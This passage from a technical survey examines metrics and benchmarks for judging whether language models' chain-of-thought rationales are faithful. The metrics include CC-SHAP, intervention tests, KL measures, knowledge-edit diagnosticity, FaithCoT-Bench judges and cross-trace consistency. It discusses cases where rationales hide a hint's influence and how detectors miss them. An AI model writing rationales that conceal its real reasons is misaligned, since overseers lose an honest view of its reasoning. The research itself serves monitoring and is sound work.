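| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, rationale after the answer | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, rationale before the answer | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

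For LLaMA 2 7B, the share of rationales judged faithful ranges from 1% to 65% depending on the test. Part of this range arises because the counterfactual edit test examines explanations written after the answer, while the other five tests examine chains of thought. Across those five alone, the share still ranges from 1% to 58%.

GPT-2's faithfulness scores depend heavily on what each test assumes an unchanged answer means. Parcalabescu and Frank found that changes to the text hardly ever affected GPT-2's answer. The biasing features and paraphrasing tests count an unchanged answer as a sign of faithfulness, so GPT-2 scores 100% on both. The early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes tests count it as a sign that the answer doesn't depend on the rationale, so GPT-2 scores 0% on all three.

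These models were also poor at the task. LLaMA 2 7B answered 23% of the e-SNLI questions correctly without a chain of thought and 32% with one, while guessing would give 33%. It is strange to test explanations of near-random answers, and stronger models might produce more consistent verdicts.

Of the existing tests, counterfactual edits agreed with CC-SHAP most often. Chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral generally had higher CC-SHAP scores than the base versions, but there was no clear pattern for Falcon models or for model size. The comparison can't show which test is correct because it has no cases where the right verdict is known. It also doesn't measure CC-SHAP's diagnosticity, which is how often it scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

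Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the tests three times on one task with seven of the models. Results from the existing tests varied a lot because the models wrote different rationales on each run, whereas CC-SHAP scores barely changed. They present this stability as an advantage, since input contributions were almost the same even when the rationales differed. It could also mean that CC-SHAP is insensitive to what a rationale states.

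### The choice of attribution method

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on a much larger scale, studying over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations by two Llama 3 models. It used LIME and a version of integrated gradients, which both take less compute than CC-SHAP's Shapley values. For each multiple-choice question, the model gave an answer and then wrote five different explanations of it.

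They measured similarity by cosine, as CC-SHAP does, and by Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the words. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, a commonsense dataset, for the lowest-scoring of the five explanations, their mean and the highest-scoring one:

| Attribution method | Cosine: lowest, mean, highest | Spearman: lowest, mean, highest |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.077, 0.082, 0.087 | 0.051, 0.185, 0.318 |
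| Integrated gradients | 0.014, 0.017, 0.020 | 0.338, 0.417, 0.491 |

The five explanations get nearly the same cosine score, which fits with CC-SHAP's stability. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it separates them more clearly. In one example, the model answered "windy" to a question about sails. The highest-scoring explanation correctly stated that wind fills sails, while the lowest-scoring one emphasised calm seas. But a wide spread doesn't prove that a score is informative, since random noise would also produce one.

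LIME and integrated gradients also give different levels of agreement, and which gives the higher level depends on the similarity measure. Mean cosine similarity is about five times as high with LIME as with integrated gradients, while mean Spearman correlation is more than twice as high with integrated gradients as with LIME.

LIME and integrated gradients also rarely agree on which explanation is best. Across 10,880 questions, they ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but with five explanations, two random rankings would agree about as much. Someone who chose the most faithful explanation by attribution agreement would therefore get a largely unrelated choice after switching attribution methods.

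Training had similarly narrow effects. Admoni and colleagues trained models to prefer the explanation with the highest Spearman score over the one with the lowest. With LIME, Llama 3.1 8B's mean score on ECQA rose from 0.182 to 0.206, but the improvements mostly didn't carry over to other attribution methods. They argue that the training didn't merely exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved. This is weak evidence, since the cosine and Spearman scores came from the same attributions.

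Agreement was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. People rated explanations from the original and trained models about equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3. Neither finding counts against the metric, because a faithful explanation can describe mistaken reasoning, and readers can't see attributions.

### Is agreement necessary for faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that a rationale can be faithful only if the input words contribute to it much as they do to the answer. Ambsdorf's master's thesis on models that answer questions about images, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2022), gives a more detailed argument. It says that a system that reliably writes faithful explanations has to model how the answer came about. The system can't do this reliably if its explanations depend on inputs that were irrelevant to the answer or ignore inputs that were important to it. Over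 many questions, the explanation and the answer should therefore depend on similar inputs.

The point about ignored inputs is convincing in a case like variant C, because a rationale that doesn't depend on the hint can't reliably disclose it. But a faithful rationale can depend on words that had no effect on the answer. If we change "Mia" to "Tom", a rationale that mentions her by name will change, while the answer stays 7. Or suppose the problem adds that Mia's brother has 2 pens, and the model writes "Her brother's pens don't count". The rationale now depends on the brother's pens, and it is accurate because the answer doesn't.

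Some words in a rationale barely depend on the input. In an example from Ambsdorf, an explanation mentioned snow although the attributions focused on the snowboarder and not the surroundings. The model had probably learned that snowboarders are usually in the snow. Articles and prepositions can also add noise, because they mostly follow from grammar.

A weaker, more plausible requirement is that the words that mattered most for the answer have at least some effect on the rationale. Cosine similarity doesn't test this, because it also penalizes a rationale for depending on additional words.

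A more serious difficulty is that a perfectly faithful chain of thought can score poorly when the answer depends on the problem only through the rationale. Suppose the model works out the 7 in its rationale and then copies it as its answer. If we mask words in the problem but keep the rationale in place, the answer may hardly change. The Shapley values for the 3, the 4, the 5 and the hint might be 0.002, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, which could be noise. Dividing them by the sum of their absolute values gives ratios of (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Comparing these with the rationale's (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) gives a score of 0.50, close to the 0.42 for variant C.

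### Agreement without faithfulness

A high score doesn't prove faithfulness either. Ambsdorf illustrates this with two programs that each take a pair of numbers. One outputs the second number, and the other outputs 1 if the second number isn't zero and −1 if it is. Both depend entirely on the second number, so they have the same attributions even though they compute different things.

The same could happen with Mia's problem. A model that had memorised the problem in training might recall the answer from the 3, the 4 and the 5. If it then wrote out the arithmetic, the rationale would depend on the same numbers as the answer but would still be a false account of how the model reached it. Variant A would probably score about as well as the original, because "12 minus 5 is 8" depends on the same numbers as "12 minus 5 is 7".

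More generally, some words stand out in any text about a problem, and an answer and a rationale can both be sensitive to them without being otherwise connected. Ambsdorf accepts that agreement does not in principle imply a faithful explanation, but conjectures that consistent agreement over a large and difficult dataset does.

Ambsdorf's own experiment gives a reason for doubt. It used a system in which one part answers a question about an image and another writes the explanation. The explainer normally receives the question, the answer and the answering part's internal features. Ambsdorf trained versions without some of these inputs, expecting agreement to be highest when the explainer received only the features and lowest when it didn't receive them. The scores below measure agreement on the words of the question, on a scale where 0.5 means a cosine of 0.

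| What the explainer receives | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.637 | 0.524 |
| Features and answer | 0.547 | 0.571 |
| Features and question | 0.481 | 0.586 |
| Features only | 0.485 | 0.646 |
| Question and answer only | 0.599 | 0.450 |

On e-SNLI-VE, the results were as expected. On VQA-X, the explainer without the features had the second-highest score, although it had no access to the image or to the process that produced the answer. Ambsdorf suggests that VQA-X was too small and biased for the other versions to learn properly, and concludes that the score may be better at confirming that a model is highly faithful than at ranking less faithful ones. But this case shows that an explainer can get a fairly high score from the question and answer alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is faithful.

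Majumder and colleagues note that no sufficient test exists for free-text explanations, because different explanations can connect to the same prediction in different ways.

### What averaging hides

CC-SHAP gives every token in the rationale the same weight, however important it is to the argument. Suppose the hint affects only the last "7" in the rationale, and every other token depends equally on the 3, the 4 and the 5. That one token has the ratios (0, 0, 0, 1) and the others have (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). With the answer's ratios still at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), the score depends heavily on the length of the rationale:

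| Length of rationale | Average ratios | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 |
| 40 tokens | (0.325, 0.325, 0.325, 0.025) | 0.28 |
| Any length, no effect of the hint | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0) | 0.24 |

In the longer rationale, the effect of the hint almost disappears, even though the hint determined the most important token. Opposite effects can also cancel out, so a word that makes one token more likely and another less likely by the same ratio has an average of 0, the same as a word that affects neither.

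Normalising each token separately makes this worse. A word like "of" may hardly depend on the problem, but its tiny Shapley values count as much as those of the decisive number. One remedy, which Ambsdorf proposes for a similar score, is to leave out tokens whose total attribution is below a threshold.

Attributing the rationale only to the prompt also leaves out the model's own earlier words. After the model writes "3 boxes of 4 make 12", the 12 in the next step can come from that sentence instead of the original numbers. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured both influences on 120 answers of at most 16 tokens from one model. The words the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. The share for generated words could be larger in a long rationale.

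Nguyen argues that both ways of assigning credit are valid because they measure different things. One measures what helped the model predict the next word, and the other measures which parts of the prompt mattered given everything already written. The prompt may still have mattered even when most of the attribution falls on the model's own words.

### Measuring dependence on the rationale directly

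A more direct approach for chains of thought is to measure whether the answer depends on the rationale or on the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes several measures of this. Some of them use masking to stop the answer from attending to, or reading directly from, part of the text. They then compare the answer's probabilities before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes:

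D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

| Measure | What it measures | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | a separate model's uncertainty about the answer after reading only the rationale | low |
| KL-DE (direct effect) | change when the answer can't attend to the prompt | low |
| KL-Nec (necessity) | change when the answer can't attend to the rationale | high |
| Grad-DE | the prompt's share of the total gradient | low |
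| Grad-Nec | the rationale's share of the total gradient | high |

Suppose that in variant C the model gives the answer 7 a probability of 0.90. This probability falls to 0.30 when the answer can't attend to the prompt and to 0.88 when it can't attend to the rationale. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, KL-DE is about 1.15 bits and KL-Nec is about 0.003 bits. Both values correctly suggest that the answer came directly from the prompt.

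To test the measures, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions with hints. They kept only cases where the hint changed the answer, and had four language models judge whether the rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen3's rationales were faithful, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek's. Qwen3 also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures.

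The KL-Nec ranking was reversed, with Qwen3 scoring as less faithful because hiding the rationale had less effect on its answers. The reversal may have occurred because a model can disclose a hint without needing the rationale. A model that writes "The prompt suggests B, so I'll choose B" has honestly reported its reason, but it could still choose B from the prompt if the rationale were hidden.

With only two models to rank, each measure had a 50% chance of ordering them correctly by luck. The models differed by a statistically significant amount on each measure, but another difference between them, such as the length of their rationales, could be responsible. The two gradient measures also aren't independent checks, because a larger share for the rationale usually means a smaller share for the prompt.

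Each measure also has weaknesses of its own:

- **Entropy** can't detect variant C, because the separate model reads only the rationale.
- **KL divergence** becomes unstable when a model is nearly certain. If masking reduces the probability of the answer from almost 1 to 0.01, the divergence is about 6.6 bits. If the probability falls to 0.000001, the divergence is about 20 bits, though the model has effectively abandoned the answer in both cases. In one model trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's uncertainty, while Grad-DE varied more smoothly.
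- **Gradient shares** depend on length. If every token had the same gradient, a prompt of 100 tokens and a rationale of 900 would give the rationale a share of 90%, ignoring the answer's own tokens. A gradient also describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a hint whose complete removal would change the answer.

Another limitation of masking is that information can still reach the answer indirectly. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, blocks the answer from attending to the question. But earlier layers have already copied some of the question's content into the tokens in between, and the answer can still attend to those. *CASE* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of thought. An answer that can't attend to the prompt can still depend on it through the model's internal states at the rationale's tokens.

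In variant C, those internal states could carry the hint even though the written rationale never mentions it. Masking the prompt would then barely change the answer, and KL-DE would wrongly indicate that the model had relied on its stated reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also describes an experiment that changes the hint itself. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a "Stanford professor's" guess in the prompt, which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the rationale and compared the effects on the answer:

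(effect of rationale − effect of prompt) / (effect of rationale + effect of prompt)

A positive value means the rationale had more influence. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the value became increasingly negative as the model relied more on the hint in the prompt. With three of the four modified training methods, it stayed near or above zero. The entropy and gradient measures generally agreed with these results. Some of that agreement may come from the design of the training methods, several of which directly discourage the model from learning to take answers from the prompt.

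The same procedure could expose variant C, but only if the researcher already knew about the hint. Changing the hint from 7 to 9 should change the answer to 9, while changing the 7 in the rationale should have little effect on the answer.

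## Tests of faithfulness metrics on known and annotated cases

Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so they need a substitute to test a faithfulness metric against. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful rationales, names two: constructed cases in which researchers control the reasons, and expert judgments of real rationales. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that both kinds of ground truth are specific to the tasks and constructions used to produce them.

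### Editing what a model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, control a model's reasons for an answer by editing facts it relies on, a method they call causal diagnosticity. Suppose they edit one copy of a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and another to place it in London. Asked whether the tower is in Paris, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Because the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is a faithful explanation for the first copy but not for the second. For the first copy, a good metric should score this explanation higher than "Because the Eiffel Tower is in London".

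Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a metric F ranks correctly. For n pairs:

diagnosticity = (1/n) Σ 1[F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)]

The term 1[…] is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure.

There are four tasks:

- **FactCheck** has yes-or-no questions about single facts, like the one about the tower.
- **Analogy** is about cities and countries. One copy learns a false capital for a country and the other keeps the true one, while both learn which country the city is in. The same analogy can then depend on different relations.
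- **Object Counting** depends on what type of thing each item is, such as a fruit or a musical instrument. The edit changes an item's type.
- **Multi-hop Reasoning** uses StrategyQA questions. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits give Genghis Khan seven children or eleven, and the answer is yes either way.

In the main experiment, the edit is a sentence at the start of the prompt that states the new fact and tells the model to use it. The explanations are synthetic texts made to match one edit or the other, rather than written by the tested model.

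Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics: simulatability, counterfactual edits, CC-SHAP and the four tests by Lanham and colleagues. The original versions of those four only record whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava instead compared the model's score for its original answer before the intervention (p) and after it (p′). The faithfulness score is |p − p′| for early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes. For paraphrasing it is 1 − |p − p′|, because rewording a faithful rationale shouldn't affect the answer.

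These are the diagnosticity scores from the preprint, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it:

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
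| *Chain of thought* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Without ties, guessing would score 0.5. Only paraphrasing beat that on every task with both models. Its scores were statistically significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight tests, but averaged only 0.55. No metric beat 0.5 by a significant margin on Multi-hop Reasoning. CC-SHAP averaged slightly higher for chains of thought, at 0.56, but that average depends heavily on its score of 0.94 for Gemma on Analogy.

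Later papers cite this study for different conclusions. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* cites it as evidence that prominent metrics often fail to beat random baselines. *CASE* cites it as evidence that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable metrics, and uses both to measure its own success. The study's abstract also names filler tokens as the best metric overall. In the table above, however, filler tokens average 0.49 and early answering 0.46, and both do far better with Qwen than with Gemma on FactCheck.

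### Ties and continuous scores

The counterfactual edits test gives only a pass or a fail, so two explanations with the same result tie, and a tie counts against the metric. Its zeros can therefore come from ties, and don't show that the test consistently favoured the unfaithful explanation. Ties also make 0.5 the wrong baseline for such a test. A random test that passed each explanation with probability p would pass the faithful one and fail the unfaithful one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

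Zaman and Srivastava also compared pass-or-fail and continuous versions of Lanham and colleagues' four tests, and the continuous version did better every time. With Qwen on FactCheck, the score for the filler-tokens test rose from 0.01 to 0.82, and the score for the adding-mistakes test rose from 0.07 to 0.49. Part of this improvement comes from removing ties, since random numbers without ties would score about 0.5. The adding-mistakes test therefore only reached chance level, while the filler-tokens test scored well above it.

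### Do the edits secure the truth?

The labels are right only if the edited fact is the model's reason. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the explanation labeled faithful was more predictable to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was on FactCheck, but less than half the time on Analogy. CC-SHAP's most extreme scores, 0.32 and 0.94, both come from Analogy, so they may reflect faulty labels more than the metric's quality.

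Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The new fact is already in the prompt, so an explanation that repeats it will be easy to predict even if the model didn't use the fact to answer.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with MEMIT, a method that edits the model's weights instead of its prompt. With Qwen on FactCheck, the filler tokens score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and the early answering score from 0.75 to 0.48. They nevertheless report correlations of at least 0.90 between the metrics' scores under the two methods, and conclude that the choice of editing method doesn't significantly alter the results. Those correlations depend on two metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score near 0 with both methods. Without them, the correlation is 0.89 for Analogy, 0.15 for Object Counting and −0.37 for FactCheck.

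The high scores also disappeared when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Filler tokens then scored 0.48 on FactCheck, and early answering scored 0.50. On Analogy and Object Counting, Qwen's explanations often didn't mention the edited fact, so it was no longer clear which explanation was faithful. Scores didn't consistently improve with model size. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on Object Counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on Analogy.

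Even perfect edits would test only one kind of unfaithfulness, an explanation that gives the wrong fact. In variant C of the pens problem, every fact in the rationale is right, but the model didn't use the arithmetic. A metric could have high diagnosticity and still miss cases like this.

Zaman and Srivastava's later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, still recommends metrics that corrupt the rationale, as part of a broader set of tools.

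Another way to know whether a rationale is faithful is to design tasks whose output shows which intermediate computations the model must have performed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a test set of such tasks, BonaFide, in 2026. According to *Two Regimes*, they found that metrics based on altering the rationale did worse than chance.

### Asking experts

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead collected human judgements of real rationales. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 378 multiple-choice questions: 100 each from LogiQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra), and the rest from the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Bio).

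Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the traces. They were told to ignore whether the answer was right, and to accept a rationale with errors if it seemed to report the model's reasoning truthfully. The guidelines distinguish post-hoc reasoning from spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but lack a real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step (24% of cases), followed by an explanation that discusses only the chosen option in detail (20%).

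The two experts worked separately at first, then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. Shen and colleagues discarded any case that remained unresolved. They report a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is the agreement after discussion, so it doesn't show how often two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

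The paper reports 1,183 labelled traces, of which 389 are unfaithful. Correctness and faithfulness were only weakly correlated (0.29), with 185 traces labelled unfaithful despite correct answers and 189 labelled faithful despite wrong ones.

### Eleven detectors

Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful rationales, counting random guessing. Besides Lanham and colleagues' tests, they included:

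- shuffling the answer options;
- removing steps;
- answer tracing, which follows the probability of the answer as the rationale unfolds;
- information gain, which here means how much the question helps to predict the rationale (ReCEval's score of the same name measures something else);
- two prompted language models, one that checks each step for errors and one that judges whether the whole rationale is faithful.

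The table gives F1 scores, in percent, averaged over the four sets of questions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in flagging unfaithful rationales. Perplexity, answer tracing and information gain have no scores for the two closed models.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Perplexity | 37.1 | 36.9 | – | – |
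| Adding mistakes | 56.7 | 47.5 | 35.1 | 40.1 |
| Option shuffling | 35.7 | 40.2 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| Removing steps | 40.3 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 39.7 |
| Early answering | 50.7 | 40.1 | 27.1 | 45.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 45.0 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 39.2 |
| Answer tracing | 50.9 | 42.6 | – | – |
| Information gain | 30.4 | 45.1 | – | – |
| Judge of each step | 66.6 | 61.5 | 51.4 | 38.9 |
| Judge of faithfulness | 73.6 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 47.4 |

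The faithfulness judge did best on average for every model, though its lead for Gemini is tiny. On Gemini's HLE-Bio traces, it scored 42.5, while removing steps scored 66.7. That reversal may come from as few as 14 traces, since the accuracies of the five intervention tests on this set are all multiples of 1/14.

Random guessing is also too easy a baseline for F1. A detector that flagged every rationale in the benchmark would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 389/1,183, or 0.33, which gives

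F1 = (2 × 0.33 × 1) / (0.33 + 1) ≈ 0.50

Early answering scored about the same on Llama's traces. On the LogiQA questions it scored 48.6, compared with 35.4 for random guessing, but its agreement with the human labels was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.11). The faithfulness judge had a kappa of 0.46 on the same traces.

The judge's scores were lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible rationales. Part of the drop comes from the metric itself, because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful rationales are rarer, and the random baseline fell too. But the judge's kappa was also lower for Gemini than for Llama (0.30 versus 0.46 on LogiQA, and 0.45 versus 0.63 on AQuA).

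### Adding entailment checks

The benchmark left out ROSCOE, entailment checks and attribution agreement. *Two Regimes* later added entailment checks, links between steps and their premises in the style of Mukherjee and colleagues, and its own judge, GPT-4o-mini. The entailment checks use an NLI model to test whether the question and the earlier steps entail each step. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) on 633 traces from Llama and Qwen.

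| Signal of unfaithfulness | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Number of steps not entailed | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Longest link back to a premise | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| Answer changes little when steps are removed | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

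The entailment check did no better than counting the steps. A longer rationale has more steps that can fail the check, and when the paper used the share of unsupported steps instead of their number, its performance fell to chance. The NLI model may still have judged the steps well, since a rationale can have either support or faithfulness without the other, as in variant C.

Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful rationales better than any metric except the judge, but it requires an answer key. In the version of the data that *Two Regimes* used, 69% of the unfaithful rationales came with wrong answers. With the original paper's labels, the share was 52%. The number of unfaithful rationales with correct answers fell from 185 in that paper to 107 in the later release. Among wrong answers, no metric except the judge could distinguish an honest mistake from an unfaithful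 rationale, and the judge detected unfaithful rationales less well there than among correct answers.

The last row of the table is well below 0.5, so removing steps tended to change the answer more when the rationale was unfaithful, which is the opposite of what the test relies on. *Two Regimes* offers an explanation. If a model can solve the pens problem by itself, it will still reach 7 after we delete "12 minus 5 is 7", so the test marks its faithful rationale as unnecessary. But deleting a step may change the answer of a model that built its steps around an answer it couldn't have found by itself.

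The step-removal test showed the same reversal in an experiment with hints, with areas of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. The researchers took problems that a model had got wrong, suggested the right answer, and kept the rationales in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. They compared these with rationales for problems that the model had solved unaided. The researchers note that this result is less independent than it looks, because a model should cope better with missing steps on problems it can already solve.

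### Detectors that use the model's internal states

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to compare the rationale with the model's computation. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, traces which of the model's internal features contributed to a few informative tokens in each sentence, and turns the results into a graph with one node per sentence. It then builds a second graph from the model's representations of the written sentences and measures the distance between the two graphs. Training on the human labels makes this distance small for faithful rationales and large for unfaithful ones.

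On Llama's traces, CIE-Scorer had an F1 of 60.8 on LogiQA and 71.5 on TruthfulQA. Its scores on AQuA and HLE-Bio were between 72 and 80, but the two are switched between two of the paper's tables. The paper calls these results the best on all four sets, but its comparison omits the faithfulness judge, which had scored 77.7 on LogiQA. The one judge it includes has exactly the same F1 scores as the original benchmark's weaker judge, which checks each step.

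Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the model's internal states into words, layer by layer, and follow how these change as the model writes. A simple classifier learns which patterns go with faithful rationales. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful rationales) averaged about 0.74 across the four FaithCoT-Bench sets and BonaFide, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

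Both detectors were trained on labelled examples, an advantage that a prompted judge or an intervention test doesn't have. On FaithCoT-Bench they learned to predict the experts' verdicts, so they would also learn any systematic mistakes in those verdicts. Neither paper tests ROSCOE or attribution agreement, so it remains unknown how well those metrics match the benchmark's labels.

### Can people label faithfulness?

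Parcalabescu and Frank, who introduced CC-SHAP, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because they cannot see the process that produced the answer. If so, the labels in FaithCoT-Bench measure something else, perhaps plausibility. Shen and colleagues agree that the process is hidden but argue that unfaithfulness often leaves visible signs in the text that experts can learn to recognise.

Their support for this is thin. They cite an article from the journal *Faith and Philosophy* and the paper in which Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading. They also leave to future work whether the signs match the model's actual decision process.

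Experts who rely on these signs can mistake an unfaithful rationale for a faithful one, or the reverse. Variant C has none of the signs, so an expert would label it faithful. *Two Regimes* shows a similar real case, in which Llama gets an algebra problem wrong, then receives a hint and writes a flawless derivation of the hinted answer. A model may also leave out a step because it is obvious, but the guidelines count skipped steps as a sign of unfaithfulness.

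One of the benchmark's examples has a questionable label. For a question about what "coma" originally stood for, the model generated a rationale that traces the word to the Greek for deep sleep, then concludes that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the Greek origin.

Labels of this kind probably favour judges that read the text. The faithfulness judge sees the same material as the experts, and its prompt describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as their guidelines, uses the same three verdicts, and gives unexplained reversals and skipped analysis as examples. A high score therefore shows that a language model can apply the experts' criteria, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the criteria identify unfaithful rationales. An intervention test that correctly detected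 variant C would score lower because it disagreed with the label.

Results on constructed cases are consistent with this concern. Wang and colleagues, using Qwen3, found that a prompted judge and information gain, a metric that doesn't judge the text, both averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.57 on the four expert-labelled sets. On BonaFide, where the design of the task determines the correct labels, information gain scored 0.74 and the judge 0.58. The judge did about as well on BonaFide as on the expert-labelled sets, so the gap comes from information gain's higher score. These results cover only one model and one constructed test set.

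Some evidence also suggests that the experts detected more than wording. *Two Regimes* trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal states to recognise rationales in which a hint had changed the answer. Without further training, the classifier could partly distinguish the rationales for wrong answers that the experts had labelled faithful from those they had labelled unfaithful, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.62. A classifier trained on the text of the same rationales scored 0.48. The experts' labels and the hint experiment seem to share something in the model's internal states that is hard to find in the text. The effect is small and depends on the model and the source of the hints. With Qwen, a classifier trained on hinted maths problems did not predict the experts' labels, and one trained on hinted logic problems predicted them only weakly.

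## Problems that appear only across several traces

Some problems show up only when traces are compared, so labeling each trace separately would miss them even if every label were correct. Suppose someone asks a model whether river A is longer than river B. The model writes that A is 900 km long and B is 700 km long, and answers yes. In a separate conversation, someone asks whether B is longer than A. The model writes that A is 600 km long and B is 700 km long, and again answers yes. Each rationale supports its answer, but the two answers contradict each other.

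A single-trace score is a function s(q, r, a) of one question, one rationale and one answer. The score of the first river trace stays the same whatever the model writes in the second. Averaging the scores doesn't help either, as we can see by listing four possible traces:

| Question | Length of A in the rationale | Length of B | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A longer than B? | 900 km | 700 km | yes | s₁ |
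| Is A longer than B? | 600 km | 700 km | no | s₂ |
| Is B longer than A? | 600 km | 700 km | yes | s₃ |
| Is B longer than A? | 900 km | 700 km | no | s₄ |

A model that always uses 900 km gets s₁ and s₄, and one that always uses 600 km gets s₂ and s₃. Both are consistent. A model that always answers yes gets s₁ and s₃, and one that always answers no gets s₂ and s₄. Both contradict themselves. But

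(s₁ + s₄) + (s₂ + s₃) = (s₁ + s₃) + (s₂ + s₄)

so the consistent models and the contradictory ones have the same average score, whatever the metric. A metric with access to the true lengths could mark down the two traces that use a false one. It would then give its lowest total to the model that is consistently wrong, because it measures accuracy and not consistency.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same argument about language models in general. They propose a consistency function that takes several questions and answers at once:

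φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 0 if the answers y₁ and y₂ are related as the questions x₁ and x₂ require, and −1 otherwise

The answer should stay the same across some pairs of questions, such as when a user adds an irrelevant opinion, and change in a definite way across others, such as when we swap the two rivers. Pres and colleagues add that consistency can't be the only goal, since it has trivial solutions. For example, a model that answered "7" to every question would never change its answer because of a user's opinion.

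### Yes to both questions

One contradiction may be an accident, so we need repeated runs. Suppose the model answers yes to "Is A longer than B?" in 90% of runs and to "Is B longer than A?" in 80%. These rates add up to 170%, although yes can be correct for at most one of the questions.

For a consistent model, the two rates of yes answers would add up to 1, even if it were very unsure of the lengths. Suppose it recalls lengths that make A longer in a fraction p of its runs, whichever way we ask. Ignoring ties, it then answers yes to the first question at a rate of p and to the second at a rate of 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the answers would contradict each other in half of all pairs of runs, but the sum would still be 1. A sum of 1.7 means the order of the rivers in the question affects the answer.

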